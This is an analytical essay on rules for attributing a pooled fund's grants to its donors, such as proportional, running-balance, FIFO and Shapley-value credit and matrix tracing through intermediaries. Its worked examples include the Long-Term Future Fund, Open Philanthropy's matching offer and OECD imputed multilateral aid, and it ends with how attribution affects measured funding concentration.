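An attribution rule is a convention for dividing a pooled fund's grants among its donors, and different rules can produce very different splits. In an invented example, a fund starts the year with 20 left over from donor A's earlier gifts. A gives another 20 in January, B gives 60 in June, and the fund grants 50 during the year.

| Attribution rule (invented fund) | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
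|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the year's donations | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| In proportion to the running balance | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First in, first out | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Everything to the majority donor | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| What would not have been granted without the donor | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The payments are the same in every row, yet A's credit ranges from nothing to 40.

### Setting earmarked money aside

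Whichever rule the analyst picks, they attribute earmarked money first. Suppose that 30 of B's 60 had to go to a named laboratory, and the fund granted the laboratory that 30. B gets credit for all of it. The other 20 of the fund's grants came from unrestricted money, so the analyst divides that 20 by one of the rules in the table. A gave 20 in unrestricted donations that year and B gave 30, so dividing in proportion to them credits A with 8 and B with 12, which brings B's total to 42.

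The main objection is that money is interchangeable. If the fund would have supported the laboratory anyway, B's condition only freed 30 of unrestricted money for other grants. That is a good reason to doubt that the earmark gave B any influence, but a weaker reason to ignore it in a tally, because the condition is recorded in a grant letter and what the fund would otherwise have done usually isn't recorded anywhere. The analyst should still cap B's credit at what the fund spent on the earmarked purpose. If the laboratory had received only 10 so far, B's other 20 would stay in the fund as a restricted balance.

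Some donors earmark money for a fund's running costs. Linch (2023), an LTFF fund manager, explained in a fundraising appeal that EA Funds raised its running costs separately, so all public donations went to grants. Open Philanthropy had been paying those costs. The analyst should exclude this money when dividing the grants, then add it to the donor's total.

### Donations, balances and dates

The simplest rule is to divide a fund's grants in proportion to the year's donations. If a donor gives c out of total donations of C, and the fund grants G, the donor's credit is G × c/C. The analyst needs only annual totals, which funds publish more often than any other figures. However, the rule doesn't account for money the fund received in earlier years and spends in this one. In the invented fund, A's leftover 20 has no effect on the result, even though the fund needed it to make all its grants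 before June.

The running balance rule includes that old money. If b is what remains of the donor's earlier gifts and B is the fund's whole opening balance, the donor's credit is G × (b + c)/(B + C). The donor's share of the money left in the fund is the same fraction, and that amount becomes b for the next year. Over the life of the fund, each donor's credits plus their share of the remaining balance add up to exactly what they gave.

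The rule needs an opening balance for each donor, which few funds publish. Its results also depend on how often the analyst recalculates. If the invented fund made half of its grants before June, all 25 would have come from A. The balance after B's gift would be 15 from A and 60 from B, so A would be credited with 5 of the second 25. A's credit for the year would be 30 instead of 20. Recalculating at every payment is more accurate, but it requires the date of every gift and grant.

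First in, first out assumes that a fund spends its oldest money first. Accountants value inventory this way, and the assumption is reasonable for a fund that raises money, spends it and then raises more. The method also never credits donors for grants the fund made before their gifts arrived. But the result depends heavily on the order of gifts. Two people who give the same amount a week apart can get very different credit for the year if that year's grants use up the first gift but not the second.

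### The majority donor

A rougher rule assigns all of a fund's grants to any donor who supplied more than half of its income. It works without itemised accounts. The error is 5% of the fund's grants when that donor supplied 95% of the income, but nearly half when the donor's share was just above the threshold. The rule always credits the largest donor with too much, so a tally that uses it throughout will overstate how concentrated the funding is.

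A 2023 study of the money behind effective altruism's movement building suggested seeing the Centre for Effective Altruism's support for local and student groups as Open Philanthropy regranting, because Open Philanthropy had supplied most of the Centre's funding until 2021. The category "CEA - imputed" in one of the study's charts seems to refer to missing amounts that the study filled in, not to money attributed to Open Philanthropy. The Centre had declined to break down its spending on its main groups programme for some years, so the study used $1 million for 2019, $2.5 million for 2021 and $2 million for 2022.

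The same study used a better method for the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF. It counted about $12 million of gifts to that fund as Open Philanthropy's and listed the other donors separately. According to Linch, Open Philanthropy supplied 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's money in 2022, when the fund paid out $13 million. Assigning all of that money to Open Philanthropy as the majority donor would have credited it with about $2 million from other donors.

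The rule is tolerable when the analyst cannot see an intermediary's accounts and one donor clearly dominates its funding. Even then, the flow table should mark the attribution as an estimate.

### What would not have been granted

The last rule in the table measures how much less the fund would have granted if the donor had given nothing. It comes closest of the rules to what a worried grantee wants to know, but it is the hardest to calculate because the result depends on what everyone else would have done.

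The credits don't have to add up to the fund's grants. Without A, the invented fund would still have had 60, enough to cover the 50 it granted, so A gets no credit. Without B, it would have had only 40, so B gets credit for 10 and nobody gets credit for the other 40. The credits can also add up to too much. If two donors each pay half of a project that needs both halves to go ahead, each one caused the whole project, and the credits total 200%.

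A donation's effect can also depend on how other funders respond. Linch wrote that when Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less and spend it on its other projects. A $1,000 public donation might then have paid for LTFF grants without increasing the LTFF's total budget.

The analyst also has to decide whether to measure a donor's effect on the fund or on a particular project. Linch cautioned that any particular grant among the appeal's highlights had a fairly high chance of being funded elsewhere. A donor could therefore be essential to the LTFF's budget but make little difference to whether a given researcher got paid. Because of these problems, estimates of what a donor caused belong in a separate analysis of dependence on donors, outside the columns that have to add up.

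### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and 2023

The LTFF is a good test case because it had one large donor, many small donors and fairly detailed reports, but its published figures are inconsistent with one another.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes about 40% of the LTFF's 2022 funding to Open Philanthropy, about 50% to direct donations and the rest to other institutions. The fund's own payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), puts Open Philanthropy's share at about 45%. The movement-building study puts it at $2.9 million, or 39%, which implies a total income of about $7.4 million.

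The grant totals are also uncertain. Linch reported that the LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022. But Bergal and colleagues give $12.16 million for the 16 months to April 2023, and the fund was spending about $1 million a month by March 2023. The next payout report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), *May 2023 to March 2024*, adds $5.36 million, for a total of $17.5 million over 27 months. Linch's figure plus the $6.67 million that the *Overview* gives for 2023 comes to $18.7 million for only 24 of those months. Linch's figure may include some grants from early 2023, or grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid. A total of about $10 million for 2022 fits the reports better.

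On these figures, the LTFF spent roughly $2.6 million more in 2022 than it received, so it must have drawn on earlier years' money. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), a report on grants made in late 2021, mentions two large gifts at the end of that year, $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from SFF. The calculation below assumes that this $4 million was the whole opening balance for 2022, which would leave $1.4 million at the end of the year.

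For 2023, the *Overview* lists $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, but there is no public total for the other donors. Linch expected the public to give about $120,000 a month without a special appeal. Eight months at that rate, plus the $1.75 million that donors gave to use up Open Philanthropy's matching offer, comes to about $2.7 million, which would make the LTFF's total income for the year about $5.8 million. Both estimates are probably low, since some donors may not have qualified for the match.

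| Rule | Credit to Open Philanthropy, 2022 (of about $10 million) | Credit to Open Philanthropy, 2023 (of $6.67 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Year's donations | $3.9 million (39%) | $3.6 million (53%) |
| Running balance | $4.8 million (48%) | $3.5 million (52%) |
| First in, first out | $4.1–5.5 million (41–55%) | $2.6–4.5 million (39–67%) |
| Majority donor | Does not apply | $6.67 million (100%) |
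| Would not have been granted | $0–5.5 million | $0–5.5 million |

These are estimates for comparing the rules, and a better record of the fund's income would change them. First in, first out gives a range because the order of gifts within each year is unknown. The zero in the bottom row applies if other funders would have replaced all of Open Philanthropy's money. The upper figures apply if nobody would have replaced it, the LTFF would have kept the same reserves, and the donors who used the 2023 match would not have given without it.

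The majority rule is the least stable. Dividing Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million by the $6.67 million of grants, a shortcut, gives 46%, so the rule doesn't automatically assign it any of the grants. Dividing by the estimated income gives 53%, so the rule assigns it all of them. A missing figure of less than $1 million therefore determines who gets credit for the whole fund.

The more careful rules give much closer results when the analyst combines the two years. Open Philanthropy's credit is then 45% by yearly donations, 50% by running balance, and between 48% and 51% by first in, first out. The order of gifts matters less over a longer period because the fund has spent nearly all of the money by the end. A tally should use the running balance where a fund publishes one, and otherwise should divide two or three years of grants among donors in proportion to their donations over the same years.

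Several missing figures would improve the estimate:

- **The LTFF's opening and closing balances.** The accounts of Effective Ventures (2022), the charity that housed EA Funds, combine all four of its funds. Their joint balance rose from £8.0 million to £19.5 million in the year to June 2022. Bergal and colleagues do give the LTFF's own reserves, about $993,000, but for 3 July 2023.
- **Total donations.** In the comments on *ea funds a simple analysis of grants*, a reply on behalf of EA Funds confirms that its public chart of donations leaves out institutional money and that no public dashboard shows every gift.
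- **The dates of large gifts.** If Open Philanthropy's $2,583,000 reached the LTFF's account only in 2022, the $2.9 million for that year may already include it, and the calculation above would count it twice.
- **The split between funds.** Good Ventures lists $3.15 million for EA Funds in February 2023, of which $150,000 was for running costs. *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* adds $3.37 million, and the foundation's entry for December 2023 another $5.03 million. None of these entries divides the regranting money between the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund.

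The direct donors' identities are also missing, and they could matter as much as the choice of rule. The movement-building study found that three donors, one of them Tallinn, gave about 79% of the $2.4 million in Infrastructure Fund donations that it tracked from 2017 to 2021. If the LTFF's direct donations were similarly concentrated, treating them as many small gifts would make the fund's support look broader than it was.

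Running costs make a smaller difference. Linch estimated the LTFF's fair share of EA Funds' costs at $400,000 a year. If Open Philanthropy paid that much on top of its $2.9 million in 2022, its share of total donations was about 42% rather than 39%.

### The two-for-one match

For six months from August 2023, Open Philanthropy gave two dollars for every dollar other donors gave to the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million for each fund. The match excluded gifts from the field's largest funders. By mid-September, Linch counted about $1.1 million in gifts and firm promises to the LTFF, or $3.3 million with the match. The LTFF had used its full match by 21 December, so other donors had given at least $1.75 million. The matched gifts and Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million came to $5.25 million.

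Open Philanthropy gave two-thirds of this money, but how much it caused the fund to receive is less clear. Without the other donors, Open Philanthropy would have paid nothing under the match, so as a group they caused the full $5.25 million. Without Open Philanthropy's offer, the LTFF would have lost $3.5 million, plus any of the $1.75 million that people gave only because of the match. If the others gave x and the match attracted a fraction q of it, the others caused 3x and Open Philanthropy caused (2 + q)x. Those credits add up to between 5x and 6x, although the fund received only 3x.

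The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, makes such credits add up by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. With Open Philanthropy as one party and all the other donors together as the second, it credits Open Philanthropy with (1 + q/2)x and the others with (2 − q/2)x.

| How to credit the $5.25 million | Open Philanthropy | Other donors | Sum |
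|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | $3.5 million | $1.75 million | $5.25 million |
| Who caused it, if the match attracted no extra gifts | $3.5 million | $5.25 million | $8.75 million |
| Who caused it, if the match attracted every gift | $5.25 million | $5.25 million | $10.5 million |
| Shapley value, no extra gifts | $1.75 million | $3.5 million | $5.25 million |
| Shapley value, every gift extra | $2.63 million | $2.63 million | $5.25 million |

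If the match attracted no extra gifts, the Shapley value gives the public two-thirds of the credit, reversing the shares by payment. This is a defensible account of who caused the money to be given, but it depends on q, which nobody measured, and on treating the other donors as a single party.

Each of those donors probably had a much smaller effect than the match implied. A $1,000 gift in September apparently brought the LTFF another $2,000. But later donors filled the match, and if they gave at least $1,000 more than was needed to fill it, Open Philanthropy would have paid its $3.5 million without the September gift. In that case, the gift added only $1,000 to the fund. A donor who gave after the match was full also added only what they gave.

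The field gained less than the LTFF did. Open Philanthropy expected that it would otherwise spend the matching money on its other grants for reducing long-term risks. An outside donor's $1 moved $2 to the LTFF from those other grants, and at most some of that $2 was new money for AI safety.

A tally should therefore credit matched money to whoever paid it, as with Anthropic's matches of its employees' gifts. A notes column can give the terms of the match, for readers who want to estimate how much would be lost if either side stopped giving.

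Crediting by payment still requires a payment record, and the LTFF's is incomplete. The *Overview* reports $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That is less than the full match alone, and Open Philanthropy also made regranting gifts to EA Funds earlier that year. Some of the matching money may have arrived in 2024, or the $3.1 million may leave out part of the earlier gifts. The public records don't show which explanation is right.

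### Splitting the cost before paying

Lightcone Commons avoids some of this work by dividing the cost of each project before anyone pays. Its rule comes from the S-process, SFF's allocation method. Each funder who wants to support a project pays P × w/W, where P is the project's cost, w is the amount that funder is giving away, and W is the total that all the interested funders are giving away.

For example, a hypothetical project needs $340,000. In the tentative budgets for the first round, Tallinn has $10 million, Moskovitz about $5 million and the LTFF about $2 million.

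| Who wants the project | Tallinn pays | Moskovitz pays | LTFF pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $200,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Tallinn and the LTFF | $283,000 | $0 | $57,000 |

The rule determines what each funder pays for each project, so an analyst should use those amounts instead of applying the funders' overall budget shares to every grant. In the second row, budget shares would credit Moskovitz with $100,000 for a project he declined to support. The errors might cancel out over a whole round, but not over its AI safety grants if some funders avoid particular kinds of AI safety work.

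Cost splitting also weakens a problem with fixed grants, where two funders who like the same project can each wait for the other to pay. A formula agreed in advance gives them less reason to wait, but one funder's grant still affects what the other spends. When the LTFF joins Tallinn on a project he would have funded alone, he pays less and can spend the difference elsewhere. The LTFF paid $57,000 towards the project but may have added nothing to the project's budget.

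The LTFF's payment still needs an attribution rule, because the fund is spending its remaining balance, which came from many donors. Tallinn could appear twice, once as a direct funder and again through SFF's earlier gifts to the LTFF.

### How the OECD attributes aid

Donor governments contribute to bodies such as the UN's World Food Programme, which pool the money and spend it in many countries. The OECD, which compiles the official aid statistics, has the most developed method for linking those contributions to where the money went. Its documentation, the *Creditor Reporting System* (2024), calls the result imputed multilateral aid.

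To calculate a donor government's imputed aid to a country, the OECD first works out what percentage of each agency's spending went to that country, using only grants and cheap loans from the agency's core resources. It then multiplies that percentage by the donor government's contribution to the agency's core resources in the same year, and adds up the results for all agencies. In the OECD's example, the World Food Programme spends 10% of its core resources in Sudan and a donor contributes $50 million to those resources, so the donor's imputed aid to Sudan is $5 million.

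Restricting the calculation to core resources is a version of dealing with earmarks first. The rest is close to dividing by the year's donations, except that the OECD calculates how much of a donor's giving went to a given country, rather than how much of a country's receipts came from a given donor. It notes that an analyst could want either figure, and it chose the first because its statistics mainly measure donors' effort.

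Suppose that in one year an agency receives C in contributions, including c from one donor, and spends D, of which R goes to one country. The part of the country's receipts attributed to the donor is R × c/C, and the part of the donor's contribution attributed to the country is c × R/D. These amounts are equal only if the agency spends exactly what it receives that year.

In 2022, the LTFF received $7.4 million from donors and granted $10 million to projects, including about $2.6 million from earlier years. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million that year, and the OECD's method counts that amount as its contribution. Dividing the grants among donors in proportion to the year's donations credits it with $3.9 million. Its share is 39% under both methods, but the OECD's amounts add up to what donors gave that year, while the proportional amounts add up to what projects received.

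The OECD's approach suits a tally of what donors gave each year, since it doesn't require the fund's opening balance. The analyst estimates a donor's AI safety giving by multiplying the gift by the fraction of the fund's grants that went to AI safety, as in the earlier estimate of roughly $2 million for Open Philanthropy in 2023. A tally built from grants to projects should instead divide those grants among the fund's donors. A total that mixes the two methods would omit some money or count some of it twice, for example when a fund holds gifts over to another year.

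The OECD has no regular method for imputing aid by sector, though it sometimes does so for special studies. The *UK Imputed multilateral share estimates quality report*, by contrast, describes how the UK government calculates its proportional share of each multilateral agency's spending by country or sector. The sector calculation is the closer model for AI safety, where the analyst is separating causes within a fund.

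Some of the OECD's warnings also apply to AI safety funds. An agency may spend a contribution years after the donor reports it, and restrictions on supposedly pooled money can break the link between what a donor gives and what the agency spends. Development banks add another problem because they lend much more than donors contribute in a year, partly by reusing repayments. AISTOF's loans could cause the same problem on a small scale.

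The OECD can do the calculation for only about 20 agencies a year, which receive about 90% of donors' multilateral aid. It leaves contributions to other agencies out of the country figures because it lacks data on where those agencies spent the money. AI safety funds more often have the opposite gap, where the grants are public but the donors are not. For example, AISTOF's grants through Manifund should stay in the table as unattributed money until AISTOF names its donors and their contributions.

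## Following money through several intermediaries

When one pooled fund donates to another, the analyst has to work out whose money the first fund passed on before attributing the second fund's grants to their original donors. The LTFF's closure is a useful real example because money from many donors went out by more than one route.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's last balance

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing the fund, which had about $3.7 million left to spend. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* assigns up to three-quarters of this, about $2.8 million, to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million or so is a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which has a new full-time team and makes early-stage grants.

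Tallinn and Moskovitz fund the Commons round directly, and some of their money may also reach it through SFF's and Open Philanthropy's earlier gifts to the LTFF. How much of that money remained in the LTFF in 2026 depends on what other donors gave later and on the attribution rule.

Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. An analyst should take the final contributions from that report, because funders could change their budgets or withdraw before the round ended. The tentative budgets, which total $24.3 million, still give an idea of how much the indirect route could matter. Moskovitz's $5 million is 20.6% of that, and the LTFF's $2 million is another 8.2%.

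| Tuna and Moskovitz's share of the LTFF's balance (assumed) | Their share of the round |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| Half, close to the estimates for 2022 and 2023 | 24.7% |
| All | 28.8% |

The ARM Fund's $2 million could widen this range, since that fund also has donors of its own.

These percentages describe the whole round, not each project, and the LTFF's managers kept the final decision over the LTFF's part. For each project, the analyst should divide the LTFF's payment among the LTFF's donors, and use the round's overall percentages only if nobody publishes the payments by project.

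Because of fees, a funder's share of the grants differs slightly from its share of the money given. Funders normally pay 5% on top of their grants: 3% for the platform and 2% for the people who evaluate projects. Lightcone waived both fees for the LTFF, so a $100,000 grant costs the LTFF $100,000 but would cost another funder $105,000 at the standard rate.

TAIF is a better example of one pool feeding another, because EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* invites donors of all sizes to contribute. If TAIF raised $2.7 million on top of the $0.9 million seed grant, a quarter of its money would come from the LTFF. A donor who supplied half of the LTFF's balance would then be the source of one-eighth of TAIF's grants, without having chosen to support TAIF.

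EA Funds rounds the seed grant to $1 million in TAIF's launch announcement, so an analyst could mistake the two announcements for records of different gifts. Both funds belong to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the transfer may not appear in any tax return as a grant between organisations, and the analyst may have to enter it in the flow table from the announcements alone.

A project can also receive money through more than one route at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the platform as a complement to SFF, so Tallinn could support the same project through both. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applicants to that separate fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the standard Commons round. One application could therefore bring in money from both Ought and the round's funders, and if Ought depends on gifts,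 its donors need tracing too.

### Adding up the routes

An original donor's share of a fund's income is the share the donor gave directly plus the donor's share of the money that came from other intermediaries. To find the second part, the analyst multiplies the share of income that each intermediary supplied by the donor's share of that intermediary's income, then adds the results.

In an invented case, fund F gives some of its money to fund C:

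| Source of income (invented) | Fund F | Fund C |
|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 45% | 40% |
| Small donors | 55% | 0% |
| Donor B | 0% | 30% |
| Other donors | 0% | 15% |
| Fund F | 0% | 15% |

A gave 40% of C's income directly. A also supplied 45% of F's money, and F supplied 15% of C's income, so A gave another 0.45 × 15% = 6.75% through F. A's total share of C's income is therefore 46.75%. The small donors who supplied the other 55% of F's money do not appear in C's own records, but their share is 0.55 × 15% = 8.25%. B's share remains 30% and the other donors' share remains 15%, so the total is 100%.

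With dozens of funds, it is easier to write the same calculation with matrices, which are tables of numbers. Table D has a row for each intermediary and a column for each original donor, and holds the shares of income that came directly from donors. Table W has a row and a column for each intermediary, and holds the shares that came from other intermediaries. An intermediary's entries in D and W together add up to 1. If U is the table of original donors' full shares, the rule is:

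U = D + WU

Solving for U gives:

U = (I − W)⁻¹D

Here I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, which works like division. In the invented case, the columns of D are A, the small donors, B and the other donors, in that order. Its rows are (0.45, 0.55, 0, 0) for F and (0.40, 0, 0.30, 0.15) for C. The only nonzero entry in W is the 0.15 that C received from F.

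The formula is easier to interpret as a sum, U = D + WD + W²D + …. The first term is money that donors gave the fund directly. The second is money that came through one other intermediary, the third through two, and so on. A spreadsheet can start with D and apply the rule repeatedly until the shares stop changing.

To turn shares into dollars, the analyst multiplies each intermediary's row by its grants to final recipients, leaving out its grants to other intermediaries. Suppose that F receives $10 million, gives $3 million to C and grants $7 million to projects. C receives $20 million in all and grants all of it to projects. Ignoring running costs, A's credit is:

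- through F: 45% of $7 million, or $3.15 million
- through C: 46.75% of $20 million, or $9.35 million

The $12.5 million total equals the $4.5 million A gave to F plus the $8 million it gave to C. An analyst who applied A's 45% share to all $10 million of F's grants would get $13.85 million, because they would count A's part of the $3 million transfer twice. Any gifts A made directly to projects should be added to the $12.5 million.

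### When money goes in a circle

Two intermediaries sometimes fund each other. Suppose that C now supplies 10% of F's income, and that F's other sources shrink in proportion, so that A supplies 40.5% and the small donors 49.5%. A's share of F now depends on A's share of C, which depends on A's share of F. Writing f and c for those two shares:

f = 0.405 + 0.10c

c = 0.40 + 0.15f

Substituting the first equation into the second gives c = 0.46075 + 0.015c, so c = 0.46075 / 0.985, or about 46.8%. A's share of F is about 45.2%.

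| Original donor (invented) | Share of F | Share of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Small donors | 50.3% | 7.5% |
| B | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Other donors | 1.5% | 15.2% |

The loop barely changes the attribution here because only 1.5% of the money (10% of 15%) makes a full circuit. Each further circuit carries 1.5% of the one before, so the amounts soon become negligible.

The equations have no unique solution, and I − W has no inverse, when a group of intermediaries gets all its income from within the group. If F's only source is C and C's only source is F, the equations become f = c and c = f, which are true for any number. Money must have entered the loop from somewhere, so the usual explanation is a missing row in the flow table, such as an unlisted donor or reserves from an earlier year. Adding that source gives the equations a unique solution, even if the analyst has to label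 it as unattributed.

When a loop is nearly closed, the donors' shares can still be calculated, but they are sensitive to small errors in the records. Suppose F gets 90% of its income from C and 10% from A, while C gets 90% from F and 10% from B. A's share of F's money is then 53%. If A really supplied 15% of F's income and C 85%, A's share would be 64%, so an error of five percentage points in the records causes an error of eleven in the result. When two bodies mostly fund each other, treating them as one intermediary and counting only the money that enters the pair from outside is safer.

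Some apparent loops are repayments. *Lightcone Commons* lets a funder give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the budget instead. The project receives only one of the two $10,000 transfers. The analyst should credit the funders who supported the project in the round and treat the first payment as an advance. If the round allocates nothing to the project, the credit stays with whoever supplied the budget.

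Economists use similar arithmetic to work out who ultimately owns companies that hold one another's shares. Brioschi, Buzzacchi and Colombo applied it to business groups in *Risk Capital Financing and the Separation of Ownership and Control in Business Groups* (1989). If someone owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of a second, their indirect stake in the second is 36%, but they control it completely because they can outvote the other shareholders at both steps. A donor's share of a fund likewise measures how much of the money came from them, which can differ greatly from their say in how it is spent. In the funding example, A's share of C is 46.8%, but A may have had no say in F's decision to support C.

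### Unknown donors further up the chain

When an intermediary's donors are unknown, the uncertainty passes to every fund it supports. The Alignment Project, a research funding programme led by the British government's AI Security Institute, is an example. UK AISI puts the money available at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and names AISTOF among the other partners. OpenAI's 21% is simple to record. AISTOF's part of the programme's grants is unattributed because AISTOF's own donors are unknown, although having a named payer makes its contribution look as complete as OpenAI's.

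The formula handles this if "unattributed" has its own column in D. In the first invented case, if nobody knew who funded F, 15% of C's income would be unattributed. A's share of C would be between 40% (if none of F's money came from A) and 55% (if all of it did). If the analyst knew the sources of half of F's income, only 7.5% of C's income would be unattributed.

Dropping the unattributed part and scaling the rest up to 100% would raise B's share of C from 30% to 35%, even though B never gave F anything. Scaling up assumes that the unknown donors are the same people as the known ones, in the same proportions, but donors who use an intermediary may do so because they differ from those who give directly.

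An error in a known donor's share of one fund usually has a smaller effect on funds further down the chain. If A supplied 55% of F instead of 45%, A's share of C would rise by only 1.5 points, because F provides just 15% of C's income. A ten-point error in A's direct share of C would carry over in full. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the direct gifts to the largest funds first, then the intermediaries that supply most of another fund's income. TAIF initially belongs in the second group because, until new donations arrive, any error about the LTFF's donors passes to TAIF in full.

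Errors can also add up. If an analyst assumes that one donor supplied half of every fund with missing records, and the true share is always lower, every error overstates that donor's contribution. Varying the assumption for all those funds together gives a more realistic range than varying it for one fund at a time.

### Gifts and grants in different years

The formula assumes that every intermediary spends money in the period it arrives. This is probably untrue of the LTFF's last balance, which could include gifts from several years. Commons funders have two months to pay after a round ends, so a late-October decision leaves little time before the new year. TAIF may spend much of its seed grant in 2027 or later. A dollar could therefore enter the LTFF in 2023, move to TAIF in 2026 and reach a researcher in 2027.

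Attributing a payment to the wrong year's donors can change the result more than a small loop does. Suppose A gave 60% of the money in F's opening balance but 20% of this year's donations to F. A's share of C is 49% if F paid C entirely from the old balance, and 43% if F paid entirely from new donations.

An extra term can account for the old money. Let B be a table with each intermediary's opening balance, as a share of all the money it had available that year, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. D and W now also have to be shares of the money available, not just of the year's income. If U₀ holds the donors' shares of the opening balances, then:

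U = (I − W)⁻¹(D + BU₀)

This applies the running balance rule to a network of funds. If half the money available to F was old and half was new, A's share of F is 40% and A's share of C is 46%. Each year's results become U₀ for the next year. The extra term also makes a closed loop solvable when its members are spending reserves from known donors.

An analyst who has exact dates does not need the matrices. They can go through the flow table in date order and track each donor's share of each fund's current balance. When F pays C, the analyst attributes the payment to F's donors according to their shares at that moment. Loops need no special treatment, because money cannot return to a fund before it has left. If F paid C in January and C paid F in June, the June payment could not have affected the January one, so A's share of C would be 46.75% rather than 46.8%.

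Few AI safety funds publish enough dates to trace money this way. TAIF could be an exception because it is starting with one known gift and plans to publish quarterly reports. EA Funds says the totals in those reports will include private grants, which the public grants database leaves out. The planned breakdowns are by cause and grant size. If TAIF also published its opening balance and the share of income from each large donor, an analyst could follow the LTFF's seed money until it ran out.

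## When attribution raises measured concentration and when it lowers it

Tracing money to its original donors raises measured concentration when a small fund depends on the field's dominant donor, and lowers it when a large fund has thousands of supporters. Many people expect only an increase compared with a measure based on a list of funders, since the same rich donors often finance several funds.

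### The two measures

The largest donor's share is that donor's giving divided by the netted total. It measures the fraction of funding that would be lost if that donor stopped giving and nobody replaced the money, but it doesn't measure how the rest is divided.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of every donor's share. In an invented field where two donors give 40% each and a third gives 20%, the index is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. If one donor gives 40% and 600 people give 0.1% each, the largest share is still 40%, but the index is about 0.16.

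Antitrust authorities use the index to judge how a merger would affect a market. For donations, it is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same donor. The index sums the squares of the donors' shares, so large shares count disproportionately. A donor with 60% of the money adds 0.36 to the index, while one with 6% adds 0.0036.

### How attribution changes the index

Suppose donor A gives a share d of a field's money directly to projects, and a regranting fund grants another share, m. A supplied a fraction f of the fund's money, and the rest came from so many small donors that their squared shares are close to zero. The other donors' shares don't change, so they cancel out of the comparison.

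If the analyst lists the fund as a donor, A and the fund together add d² + m² to the index. After attribution the fund disappears from the list and A's share grows to d + fm, which adds (d + fm)². Subtracting the first amount from the second gives:

change = 2fdm + f²m² − m² = m[2fd − (1 − f²)m]

The first two terms come from A's larger share and raise the index, while the last comes from removing the fund and lowers it. If A supplied the whole fund, f is 1 and the index rises by 2dm, as it would after a merger between two companies with market shares d and m. Otherwise, it rises only when 2fd is greater than (1 − f²)m.

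| Invented cases | Small fund, dominant donor | Large fund, broad base |
|---|---|---|
| A's direct share (d) | 60% | 10% |
| Fund's share (m) | 10% | 30% |
| Part of the fund's money from A (f) | 50% | 20% |
| Effect of A's larger share | +0.0625 | +0.0156 |
| Effect of removing the fund | −0.0100 | −0.0900 |
| Change in the index | +0.0525 | −0.0744 |
| A's share after attribution | 65% | 16% |

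The left-hand column uses the figures for donor D and fund F from the netting example. Removing a fund with 10% of the money barely lowers the index, but adding five percentage points to a donor who already has 60% raises it noticeably. The LTFF was in roughly fund F's position in 2023, when it was small compared with Open Philanthropy, which supplied about half of its money.

In the right-hand column, the fund was the largest name on the list. Most of its money came from people who each gave very little, so the analyst removes the fund's large share and adds only six points to A's. A big public appeal with one moderately large backer would produce a similar result.

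### How much of the fund the donor has to supply

The direction of the change depends on f and on how large A's direct giving is compared with the fund's grants. If r stands for d/m, the index rises when:

f > √(r² + 1) − r

| A's direct giving, compared with the fund's grants | Part of the fund A must supply before the index rises |
|---|---|
| One-third as large | 72% |
| Equal | 41% |
| Twice as large | 24% |
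| Six times as large | 8% |
| Ten times as large | 5% |

A supplies 50% of the small fund, far above the 8% needed in that case, and 20% of the large fund, far below the 72% needed there. An analyst therefore doesn't always need good records of a fund's income to know which way the index will move. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 were roughly ten times the LTFF's, so the index moves in the same direction under every payment-based estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of LTFF funding. Good records matter most when the donor and the fund are of similar size.

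The largest donor's share follows a different rule. If A is already the largest donor, attribution raises that share by fm, however many small donors the fund has. If the fund is the largest and no other donor is close in size, the largest share rises only when d + fm is greater than m.

The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose that A and the fund each have 30% of a hypothetical field, and that A supplied 20% of the fund's money. Attribution raises the largest share from 30% to 36%. But A and the fund together added 0.18 to the index before attribution, while A alone adds 0.13 afterward. It would be true to say either that attribution raised concentration or that it lowered it, so anyone making such a claim should name the measure.

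### When the other donors are few or unknown

Counting all of a fund's small donors as one donor, much as the 2017 tax proposal treated anonymous gifts, overstates the index. In the last example, that combined donor would account for 24% of the field's money and add 0.058 to the index, turning a fall of 0.050 into a rise of 0.007. In the broad-based case, it would shrink the fall from 0.074 to 0.017.

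Knowing the number of donors is enough to correct most of this error. If n donors supplied equal parts of the remaining money, they add ((1 − f)m)²/n to the index. With 100 equal donors, this term falls from 0.058 to less than 0.001. A fund could publish its donor count without naming anyone.

Equal gifts are unlikely, however. Three donors gave about 79% of the tracked donations to the LTFF's sister fund from 2017 to 2021. If three people gave equal amounts that made up the same share of the other donors' money in the broad-based case, each would account for about 6% of the field. The index would then fall by 0.062 instead of 0.074.

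A second large donor can reverse the result. Suppose in the broad-based case donor B gives 20% of the field's money directly and also supplies half of the fund's money. Attribution raises B's share to 35%, and the index rises by 0.008. The analyst has to add up the effects on all the fund's large donors before subtracting the fund's squared share.

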